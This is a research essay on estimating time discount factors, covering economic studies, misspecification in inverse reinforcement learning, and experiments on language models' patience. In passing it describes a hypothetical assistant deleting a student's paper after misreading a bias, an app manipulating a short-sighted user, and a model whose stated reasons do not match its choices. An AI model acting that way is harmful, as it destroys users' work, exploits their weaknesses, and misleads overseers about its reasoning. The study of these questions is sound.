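People's choices in reward schemes may reflect γ, but they also depend on the size of the reward. Rossi's *Lower Price or Higher Reward?* (2018) models petrol purchases to compare how much drivers value rewards with how much they value the money they spend. This relative value is easy to confuse with γ, but it is a different quantity.

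Suppose a driver normally fills up once a week and needs n more purchases to earn a gift. Filling up this week instead of skipping it brings the gift forward by a week, which is worth (1−γ)γⁿ⁻¹ times the gift's value. With γ = 0.8 per week, this incentive rises from 2.7% of the gift's value with ten purchases to go to 20% at the last one. With γ = 0.99, it rises only from 0.9% to 1%, so a driver who keeps a steady pace may be very patient or may be ignoring the scheme. *Do Frequency Reward Programs Create Switching Costs?* uses a dynamic model to measure how much such incentives grow as customers advance through a scheme.

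Textbooks allow a more direct comparison because students can resell them. Abbring and Daljord cite a 2009 study by Chevalier and Goolsbee, who assume that the expected resale price doesn't affect what a student gains from the book now. A student who expects to resell a book for $50 in four months should be willing to pay about $48 more for it at the solar households' discount rate, but only $8 more at the phone customers' rate. The assumption could fail when a new edition is due, since this lowers the resale price and may also make the old edition less useful in class.

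### Why the estimates differ

The table converts the estimates to annual terms. It includes the 2026 estimate for Iowa farmers from the section on exclusion restrictions.

| Choice | Estimated γ | γ per year | Annual rate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus engines | 0.98 and 0.9999 per month fit about equally well | 0.78 to 0.999 | 0.1% to 27% | Running costs rise in a straight line |
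| Solar panels | 0.9884 per month | 0.87 | 15% | Households trust the subsidy |
| Corn planting | 0.681 to 0.848 per year | 0.681 to 0.848 | 18% to 47% | Good market conditions make repeat planting more rewarding |
| Prescription drugs | 0.961 per week | 0.13 | 690% | Patients understand the contract and have cash |
| Phone minutes | 0.90 per week | 0.004 | 24,000% | Customers' taste for calls is stable and they track their minutes |

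The highest rates come from the choices with the shortest delays. This may be partly because the conversion to annual rates assumes that people discount every week by the same proportion. Suppose people overlook 20% of any future cost, whether it is a month or a decade away. An analyst would then estimate γ at 0.946 per week from a four-week delay, a rate of about 1,700% a year, but would find a rate of only 2.3% a year from a ten-year delay. Present bias would produce a similar pattern, so the annual figures for drugs and phone calls are not reliable forecasts of how people treat rewards a year away.

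Borrowing limits can also raise the estimated discount rates. A patient with $30 left until the end of the month may have to care more about today's price than December's. This explanation is weaker for solar panels, because mortgage rates were between 3.6% and 5.3% and the government subsidised loans for green investments from 2009 to 2011. Some households may still have been unable or unwilling to borrow.

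In the drug study, knowledge of the gap probably affected how patients responded to it. The response seemed to grow over the first years of the programme, and Einav and colleagues suggest that patients or pharmacists may have been learning about the gap. It seems less likely that patients became more farsighted in so short a time. Zurcher, by contrast, had over 20 years of experience in bus maintenance.

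Differences between people can also distort a single estimate. If half the patients ignored a cost twelve weeks away and half discounted it at 5% a year, their average response would match a weekly γ of about 0.94, or a yearly γ of about 0.05, which describes neither group. Einav and colleagues assume one γ for everyone because the data make it hard to estimate more than one. De Groote and Verboven let γ vary with the characteristics of each neighbourhood and found discount rates between 13.3% and 16.9% for 90% of households. But a neighbourhood contained 295 households on average, so neighbours could still have differed widely.

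Only one of these explanations, that people differ in how much they care about later rewards, concerns time preference. A borrowing limit restricts what someone can do, distrust is a belief about whether the reward will arrive, and inattention is closer to limited planning. All of them can be useful for predicting behaviour under the same conditions, but they call for different remedies, such as a loan for the patient who is short of cash or a reminder for the customer who has lost count.

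### Whether one person has one discount factor

None of these studies observes the same people making different kinds of decisions, so they cannot show whether γ is a stable trait. The solar study comes closest, because each household received several kinds of benefit from the same panels. When De Groote and Verboven estimated separate discount factors, the discount rate was about 8% a year for the certificate payments and 240% for lower electricity bills and tax credits. The second estimate was imprecise, and the difference was just short of statistically significant (p = 0.058). If the difference is real, impatience alone cannot explain it, because a euro saved on a bill is worth as much as a euro of subsidy.

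De Groote and Verboven note that recent studies found that car buyers valued future fuel costs correctly or undervalued them only moderately. Buyers may understand familiar petrol bills better than a new subsidy, or people who buy cars may differ from those who consider solar panels.

A discount rate estimated in one domain can therefore give badly wrong predictions in another. On average across system sizes and months, a solar system in Flanders cost €20,700 and brought in about €230 a month from certificates and lower bills. At the solar households' own discount rate, 20 years of those benefits are worth about €18,400 at the time of purchase, and tax credits covered the rest of the cost for many of them. At the rate from the drug study, the same benefits are worth about €1,200. An analyst who used that rate would predict that almost nobody would install panels, but 8.3% of Flemish households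 had done so by the end of 2012.

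## What a wrong discount factor does to a learned reward

Analysts often have to assume a discount factor, and the rewards they infer can fit the data perfectly even when the assumption is wrong. The harm from a wrong assumption depends on how they use the rewards.

### Three now or ten later

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.5 can take a reward of 3 now or 10 after two steps. The 10 is worth only 2.5 to it now, so it takes the 3. An observer who knows the immediate reward is 3 but assumes γ = 0.95 will conclude that the later outcome is worth less than about 3.3. If the agent can then choose between that outcome and one worth 5, both available immediately, the observer will recommend the one worth 5, and the agent will get 5 instead of 10.

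Noisy choices lead to the same mistake. With σ = 1 the agent waits 38% of the time, and the observer matches this figure by valuing the later outcome at 2.77. The fit is perfect at a delay of two steps but fails at other delays:

| Delay of the later outcome | Agent chooses it | Observer predicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 44% |
| 1 step | 88% | 41% |
| 2 steps | 38% | 38% |
| 3 steps | 15% | 35% |
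| 5 steps | 6% | 30% |

A change in the transition probabilities exposes the error only if it affects timing. If the later outcome has a 50% chance of never arriving, its value halves for both the agent and the observer's model, so the prediction is still correct. But if each step of the wait has a 50% chance of making no progress, the average wait doubles to four steps. The agent then chooses to wait 13% of the time, while the observer predicts 32%.

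The error is harmless if the observer only wants to predict choices at the original delay. Giving advice may not require the true reward either, if the situation stays the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that recommending whatever a learning agent last did in the same state loses little more in total than the agent's own mistakes do. Rewards matter more in new situations. In one such case, Yao and colleagues' toy domain, about 40% of the rewards that fitted two experts led to a loss of more than half of the available value.

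### How small an error is safe

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study when a wrong model of behaviour still leads to a good enough reward. They count a learned reward as good enough if it has the same best policies as the true one or, under a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order. They prove that under either standard the observer needs exactly the right γ, unless the agent's actions don't affect what happens next. The observer also needs exactly the right transition probabilities.

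A wrong value for the choice noise σ does less harm than a wrong discount factor. Under the soft rule, it only rescales the learned reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that, contrary to their expectation, a nearly correct γ does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies. To measure how far apart two rewards are, they remove any differences that cannot affect the ranking, such as potential shaping, and scale both rewards to the same size. Half the straight-line distance between the results is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart.

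They call an assumed model *ε-robust* to a different, true model if every reward that fits the agent's behaviour under the assumed model is within ε of the true reward. The assumed model must also meet this bound when it is correct, and it must be able to produce every policy that the true model can. Their Theorem 4 covers any model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, including strict maximisation and the soft rule. If γ is wrong by any amount, such a model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. Theorem 5 gives the same result for errors in the transition probabilities.

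Potential shaping cancels out at only one discount factor. In Skalse and Abate's three-state example, an agent can go straight to its destination or take a detour through one extra state. Suppose we add 95 to the reward for the first step of the detour and subtract 100 from the reward for the second. These changes cancel at γ = 0.95 but make the detour better by 1 at γ = 0.94. Larger changes in the same ratio can make the detour better by any amount, and reversing their signs would make it worse.

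This is a worst case, because the theorem allows any reward function. To change the value of a decision by 1, the hidden additions have to be around 100 when γ is wrong by 0.01, but only about 2.2 when it is wrong by 0.45, as in the first example. Small errors in γ are therefore most dangerous when large costs and benefits nearly cancel, as they can when a household buys solar panels. For instance, paying 100 now for 106 one step later gains 0.7 at γ = 0.95 but loses 0.4 at γ = 0.94.

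The standard is also very strict. Skalse and Abate show that the soft rule fails it if the observed policy is wrong by any amount, and a policy estimated from a finite sample almost always has some error. Failing this standard is therefore weak evidence that an error of 0.01 in γ usually does much damage.

One way to avoid the problem is to restrict the possible rewards. In the 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate argue, for example, that γ has no effect on which policies are best if the agent is rewarded for only one transition. This is true if every action has only one possible result, but not in general. Suppose a shortcut reaches the rewarded transition in one step half the time and otherwise leads to a dead end, while a safe route always reaches it in three steps. The shortcut is better only if γ is below about 0.71.

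### Simulated demonstrators with the wrong horizon

Simulations give a better idea of typical errors. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) simulated demonstrators in random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators planned optimally, some looked only a few steps ahead, and others discounted hyperbolically. Each type also had a noisy version.

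Some of the algorithms that inferred the rewards assumed an optimal demonstrator. Others used a neural network to learn how the demonstrator planned, either from 7,000 examples with known rewards or by starting from an optimal planner and adjusting it. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner would collect using the inferred rewards:

| Demonstrator | Exact planner, assumes optimal | Network, assumes optimal | Network, learns from known rewards | Network, starts from optimal |
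|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98% | 87% | 87% | 89% |
| Myopic | 88% | 83% | 81% | 83% |
| Naive hyperbolic | 96% | 86% | 91% | 88% |
| Noisy, otherwise optimal | 9% | 9% | 91% | 91% |
| Noisy and myopic | 83% | 78% | 96% | 92% |
| Noisy and naive hyperbolic | 48% | 53% | 99% | 76% |

With an exact planner, treating a myopic demonstrator as optimal lowered performance by about 11 percentage points. Treating a noisy demonstrator as optimal lowered it far more, but noise did much less damage when the demonstrator was also myopic. The results therefore depend heavily on the details of the simulation.

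The grids may also make a wrong horizon look less harmful than it is. Shah and colleagues suggest that an algorithm can score well just by finding the best square, which it can do if the demonstrator eventually goes there. A task with many competing rewards at different delays would be a harder test.

Learning the demonstrator's planning method helped in many of the noisy cases, but the neural network that learned it was inaccurate. For an optimal demonstrator, replacing the exact planner with a network did about as much harm as mistaking a myopic demonstrator for an optimal one. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend combining learning from data with existing knowledge of human biases.

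Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, avoided the network's errors by calculating the probability of each candidate reward exactly. They used 20 random decision problems with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards. They measured *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true reward and is very high when an observer is confident and wrong. An observer who learns nothing and considers all 64 candidates equally likely has a loss of 4.2, while one who gives the true reward a probability of 0.1% has a loss of 6.9.

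When the demonstrator had a systematic bias, assuming that it was rational apart from noise could be worse than ignoring its behaviour. For example, a myopic demonstrator may go to a small reward nearby because it cannot see a large one further away. An observer who thinks the demonstrator saw both will conclude that the large reward is not much better than the small one.

Assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength often gave better results than assuming noisy rationality. So did assuming a low γ for a demonstrator with a limited planning depth, or a limited planning depth for one with a low γ. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite this work as evidence that a more accurate model of behaviour can reduce the error, even though no model of people will be exactly right.

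Chan and colleagues also found that myopia can make rewards easier to infer if the observer models it correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, they varied how many steps ahead the driver planned:

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true reward (1 = same direction) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

The similarity scores come from a second inference method. Guessing among four equally likely rewards gives a loss of 1.386, so the driver with a horizon of seven revealed almost nothing about its reward. It merged between two other cars whatever its reward was. With a shorter horizon, the driver left the road to overtake if it valued speed highly enough and merged otherwise, so the observer could rule out about half of the candidate rewards.

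In the random problems, every bias except a distorted view of gains and losses could be more informative than perfect rationality. But Chan and colleagues compared each bias at its most informative strength, so the result does not show that a typical short-sighted person is easier to understand. The benefit also depends on knowing the bias, and the observer may have no way to learn it from the same choices.

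### Separating the planner from the reward

All of these studies assume something about how the demonstrator plans, such as which biases it might have. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without such assumptions. Their *planner* is whatever turns an agent's reward into a policy, including its discounting and any biases. An observer has to infer both the planner and the reward from the policy, and any reward will fit if the planner can ignore it and always produce the observed behaviour.

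Watching the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because the planner could ignore the reward in all of them. For any policy the observer follows, some possible reward makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann define simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward together, and argue that three useless explanations are among the simplest:

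- The agent has no preferences, and its planner always produces the observed policy.
- The agent is completely myopic and gets a reward of 1 for each action it was seen to take.
- The agent gets −1 for each of those actions and always chooses the action with the worst immediate reward.

A realistic explanation is longer because it has to describe the person's actual biases and goals. Reversing both its planner and its reward produces an opposite explanation that is almost as short. These arguments depend on the programming language used to measure length, so Armstrong and Mindermann call the resulting propositions "semi-formal".

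Shah and colleagues accept that some assumptions are necessary but try to keep them modest. They assume that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks, and that the demonstrator either is close to optimal or has known rewards in some of the tasks. Without near-optimality or known rewards, their algorithm failed as Armstrong and Mindermann would expect. When the network did not start from an optimal planner, the inferred rewards were worth only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet for noise-free myopic demonstrators, this version predicted 63% of actions in new grids, while the version that started from an optimal planner predicted 56% but recovered 83% of the reward.

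Modest assumptions can therefore be enough in a simulation where they are roughly true. Checking whether they are true of people is harder because, as Chan and colleagues point out, nobody has direct access to a person's true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because observation alone cannot establish them. They add that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they share some of these assumptions and designers might be able to use them.

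### Whether to adopt a person's discounting

Suppose a system knows that the person it serves has γ = 0.5 and values the later outcome at 10. It could recommend the earlier outcome, worth 3, which the person would choose, or plan with γ = 0.95 and recommend waiting. Which it should recommend depends partly on whether the person's discounting is part of the planner or the reward.

If the person is impatient only because they plan badly, correcting their discounting would help them get what they want. Shah and colleagues take this approach with their myopic demonstrator, describing its short horizon as a limit on computation and planning optimally with the rewards they infer. The smoker who wants to quit is a more realistic case. Copying that person's discounting would mean helping them keep smoking.

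But γ = 0.5 could also be a correct response to a 50% chance that the opportunity will disappear at each step. A system that treated this discounting as a bias would make the person worse off. Shah and colleagues give a more extreme example of misreading a bias. A student plans to finish a paper early but underestimates how long it will take and ends up working late into the night. A system that attributes this to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys the late nights and delete the paper so the student can write it again.

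There is also a technical reason to plan with the person's own γ. With any other γ, rewards that explain the person's behaviour equally well can lead to different plans, even if the model of the person is correct. In the detour example, the additions of 95 and −100 cancel at the person's own γ but not at the corrected one. A system that corrects someone's discounting therefore needs more information about their rewards than their behaviour provides.

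If a person's preferences change over time, the designer of a system that adopts their discounting still has to decide which preferences the system should follow. In Skalse and Abate's gym example, a system that always followed the person's current preferences would help them buy the membership and then help them avoid using it.

The distinction between planner and reward also affects what counts as manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system may be manipulating people if it pushes them into situations where their choices serve their own rewards very badly. An app that keeps tempting a short-sighted user with small immediate rewards would meet this definition if the user plans badly, but might not if the user really cares little about the future.

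Before deciding what to recommend, a system can sometimes find out why a person takes the 3. It can point out the later outcome and guarantee that it will still be there in two steps. If the person still takes the 3, the case for recommending it is stronger.

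## Tests of patience in language models

Researchers usually test a language model's patience with the same questions they ask people, which offer a choice between a smaller sum of money sooner and a larger sum later. They then fit a discount function to the answers.

Language models look more patient than people on a standard 27-question test. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave the test to several models in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* and fitted the hyperbolic weight 1/(1+kt), with t in days. The human figures come from earlier research by Kirby and colleagues.

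| | k per day | Days until a reward loses half its value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Claude and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 625 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 |
| People in the control group | 0.013 | 77 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 40 |

A more thorough test of the two Qwen models gave very different results. Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed the later amount in each of the 27 questions until the model's choice flipped, stopping at 20 times the immediate amount. For Qwen3-4B, the median k was 0.018, seven times the first estimate and higher than the human figure. Estimates from single questions went as high as 0.657. The models' answers to the original questionnaire had given little sign of this, because they were nearly as consistent as people's (89% to 93%, compared with 96%).

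When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning before answering, its choice flipped on only 10 of the 27 questions, and the average k leaves out the other 17. On one of those 17, it took $31 today over $620 in a week, which would require a k above 2.7. The average k was 0.043 in these runs and 0.076 without written reasoning, but because of the omitted questions, the lower average may not mean that the model became more patient.

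### Sensitivity to the prompt

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tested how far instructions can change a model's answers. They gave 12 models a list of eight questions, each offering a choice between two payments. Option A paid out in one week, and its amount fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the last. Option B always paid 20 cents in four weeks. Each model had to give the number of the first question at which it would choose B.

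Mazyaki and colleagues converted these answers into discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95, apparently for the whole three-week gap. The scale is too coarse to measure ordinary patience, because an agent that discounts at 5% a year and one that discounts at 140% a year would both switch at the second question.

The main test compared a prompt telling the model to be future-oriented with one telling it to be present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to the largest possible difference of 0.33. GPT-4o discounted more when told to be future-oriented. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini also favoured later payments in the role of a finance minister and earlier ones in an imagined national disaster. No model's answers clearly depended on whether it was playing someone in Iran, the USA or Europe. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, while Llama 3.1 8B gave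 scattered answers to the same question.

These results show which models can adopt a time orientation on request, which may be useful in an assistant. They are weaker evidence of how patient a model is without such a request. The paper's abstract also mentions a comparison with human decision-makers, but the text gives no human results.

The order of the options can affect a model's choice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a payment of $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year payment every time when it was listed second, but only 23% of the time when it was listed first. Its average of 62% therefore mostly reflects the order, not a mild preference for waiting. GPT-5.4 chose the ten-year payment 92% of the time in one order and 83% in the other. It also responded to the amount, choosing to wait 62.5% of the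 time for $100,000 and every time for $300,000, so its answers look more like a real preference.

### Whether longer waits need larger rewards

An agent that discounts should require more money for a longer wait. With γ = 0.99 per day, for example, it would require 7% more to wait a week and 35% more to wait 30 days.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families follow this pattern. One set of questions offered between $11 and $80 today or a larger amount, up to $85, after a delay of one week to six months. A second set used smaller amounts and delays of up to six weeks, and sometimes delayed both payments. The prompt told the model to weigh the payoff of waiting against the time. Tak and colleagues then fitted the log odds of choosing the later payment as

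b₀ + b₁ × delay + b₂ × premium

where the premium is the percentage by which the later payment exceeds the earlier one.

Most models did not show the expected pattern. Qwen3-4B, even with its reasoning mode on, needed a smaller premium for a longer delay, which no γ between 0 and 1 can explain. Qwen3-8B did need larger premiums for longer delays, but the amounts changed when Tak and colleagues turned its reasoning mode on or off.

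Poor arithmetic is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the same paper, Qwen3-4B with reasoning handled lotteries well, switching from a sure payment to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff began to exceed the sure payment. Tak and colleagues relied on published findings about human discounting and did not give people the same questions, so the comparison with people is indirect.

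Deadlines caused similar problems for a related model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Some of Rios-Sialer and colleagues' questions about the six-month and ten-year payments set a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month payment could meet. The model still chose the ten-year payment about half the time, mostly because it picked whichever option was listed first. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 made almost no mistakes, so results from small models may not apply to stronger ones.

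Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the Claude models' success to a simple rule of choosing the short-term option for any deadline under ten years. But correct reasoning would produce the same answers, because the ten-year payment can only meet a deadline of ten years or more. The smaller Claude models became sensitive to the order of the options at deadlines of 20 and 50 years, which is better evidence for a simple rule.

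### Steering a model towards the long term

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that affect its choices between short-term and long-term options. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Researchers can test whether a component affects a choice by copying its activity from one run of the model into another and seeing if the choice changes. The largest effects came from parts of layers 17 to 35, especially the attention component of layer 24, which combines information from different words.

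They then added a fixed pattern of activity, called a steering vector, to the model as it ran. Adding it at layer 22 made the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one about 3.4 times as high. In open-ended answers, the model's advice shifted from urgent problems towards long-term strategy. Stronger steering made the text worse.

Changing a model's choices by steering its activity is stronger evidence that the activity influences those choices than a correlation between activity and answers. A simple classifier read the model's time orientation best at layer 26, with 99.2% accuracy, but steering at that layer had much less effect. So information can be easy to find in a layer where changing it has little influence on the choice.

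However, the experiment does not measure a discount factor, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the steering evidence "suggestive". The vector might make the model favour the language of long-term planning without changing how it weighs delayed rewards. One could test whether the effect depends on the length of the delay, as a change in γ would imply, or is the same for any option described as long-term. The same layers also contain information about errors in earlier steps of a calculation, so they are not specific to time.

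### Repeating human answers

The main difficulty with questions about money is that models have been trained on text about human discounting. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked DeepSeek how it had chosen question 7 as its switching point, it referred to the economist David Laibson's work on hyperbolic discounting and described its answer as a simulation of a likely human response. When they asked the original question again, it chose question 5. Qwen3 gave a similar explanation and changed its answer from 5 to 4.

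A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. In one of Rios-Sialer and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B wrote almost identical reasons for preferring $47 today whether the later payment was $924 or $925, but it chose the later payment when it was $925. DeepSeek's explanation is therefore weak evidence that it copied human answers, but it shows that the model had learned enough about the research to do so.

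A model's answers can also reflect a popular idea about people that the data contradict. When prompted to answer as a heroin patient and to reason first, Qwen3-8B chose the later payment on 22 of the 27 questions. It even chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately, with the stated reason that waiting might help with impulse control. The real patients were less willing to wait than the control group.

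A model also has no obvious use for money, and the payments are hypothetical. The experimenter knows how many dollars each option offers but not whether they are worth anything to the model, so the reward is again unknown.

Even if the answers were consistent, they might not predict what the model does in a task. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, found such a mismatch for altruism. In one-off allocation questions, three models gave roughly equal weight to their own payoff and a partner's, but in games lasting up to five rounds, they gave almost no weight to the partner's. Questions about patience could mislead in the same way.

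### Patience inferred from actions

At least two studies from 2026 infer discounting from a series of decisions by models. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) uses a job search in which a worker receives one offer at a time and either accepts it or waits for another.

A simple version shows how this can reveal γ. Suppose wages are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, an accepted job lasts forever, and waiting pays nothing. The best plan is to accept any wage above a threshold w, where

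w = γ/(1−γ) × (100−w)²/200

The threshold is 27 for γ = 0.5, 63 for γ = 0.9 and 87 for γ = 0.99. If an agent wants high wages and plans correctly, an observer can therefore infer its γ from the lowest wage it accepts. But an agent with γ = 0.99 that considers only one further offer would accept anything above 49.5, and an observer who assumed full planning would estimate its γ at about 0.80.

Cook and colleagues recovered discount factors from the models' decisions in a job-search problem, but found these decisions harder to explain with stable preferences than the models' decisions in simple games about sharing money. They report stable discounting under tightly controlled prompts, so much of the instability may come from the wording of the prompts. The models' written reasoning also referred to economic research, so a model could be reproducing a textbook solution, in which case the estimate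 would reflect the textbook's discount factor.

Abels and colleagues fitted a discount factor to the actions of Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games about shared resources. Their model of behaviour also includes a probability that the agent considers only the current round. With a discount factor of 0.7, a reward has a weight of 0.7 one round away and 0.49 two rounds away. If the agent instead ignores the future 30% of the time and otherwise doesn't discount, the reward has an average weight of 0.7 at either distance.

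A model that allowed for discounting, short planning, random errors and a tendency to repeat the last action predicted new choices better than one that assumed optimal planning. This alone does not show that the agents discount, because any of the other three could explain it. Some of the games also provide little information about the discount factor γ. In a game about contributing to a common fund, for instance, a contribution affects later rounds mainly through the partner's reaction, so an agent's choices reveal little about its patience when the partner always contributes the same amount.

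### What a better test would need

A task-based test of patience needs rewards that the experimenter knows, but telling the agent to maximise its total points would prevent the test from measuring the agent's own discounting. An agent that follows this instruction should not discount at all, so any apparent impatience would reflect poor planning or a failure to follow the instruction. Without the instruction, the agent might not value the points.

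A compromise is to tell the agent that points are good without mentioning time. The experimenter then offers the same rewards at several equally spaced delays and estimates γ, as before, from the ratio of successive falls in the log odds of waiting. Language models suit this method because the experimenter can repeat a decision thousands of times from the same starting point, with no memory of earlier attempts. The experimenter can also change the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. If the model answers with a single word and no prior reasoning, doubling the temperature halves the log odds but leaves the ratio of successive falls unchanged, so an estimate of γ that changes with temperature would be suspect.

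A test of patience also has to control for planning ability, because poor planning can look like impatience. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) describes agents that fall into "myopic traps" because they choose each step by how good it looks at the time. This can happen even when they have full information about where each action leads. The experimenter would therefore have to state the final result of each option, as in the test suggested earlier for people.

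Comparing three versions of a choice could then separate the main explanations. In this example, a patient agent that plans well would always choose the later reward:

| Type of agent | Question about money | Unfamiliar task | Same task with final results stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts steeply | Sooner | Sooner | Sooner |
| Patient, but plans only a few steps ahead | Later | Sooner | Later |
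| Patient in tasks, but repeats human answers about money | Sooner | Later | Later |

The task should be unfamiliar so that the model cannot recall a published solution. Stating the results of each choice makes the task look more like a standard question about patience. The experimenter should therefore describe them in the task's own terms, such as the number of parts a factory will produce, without mentioning money.
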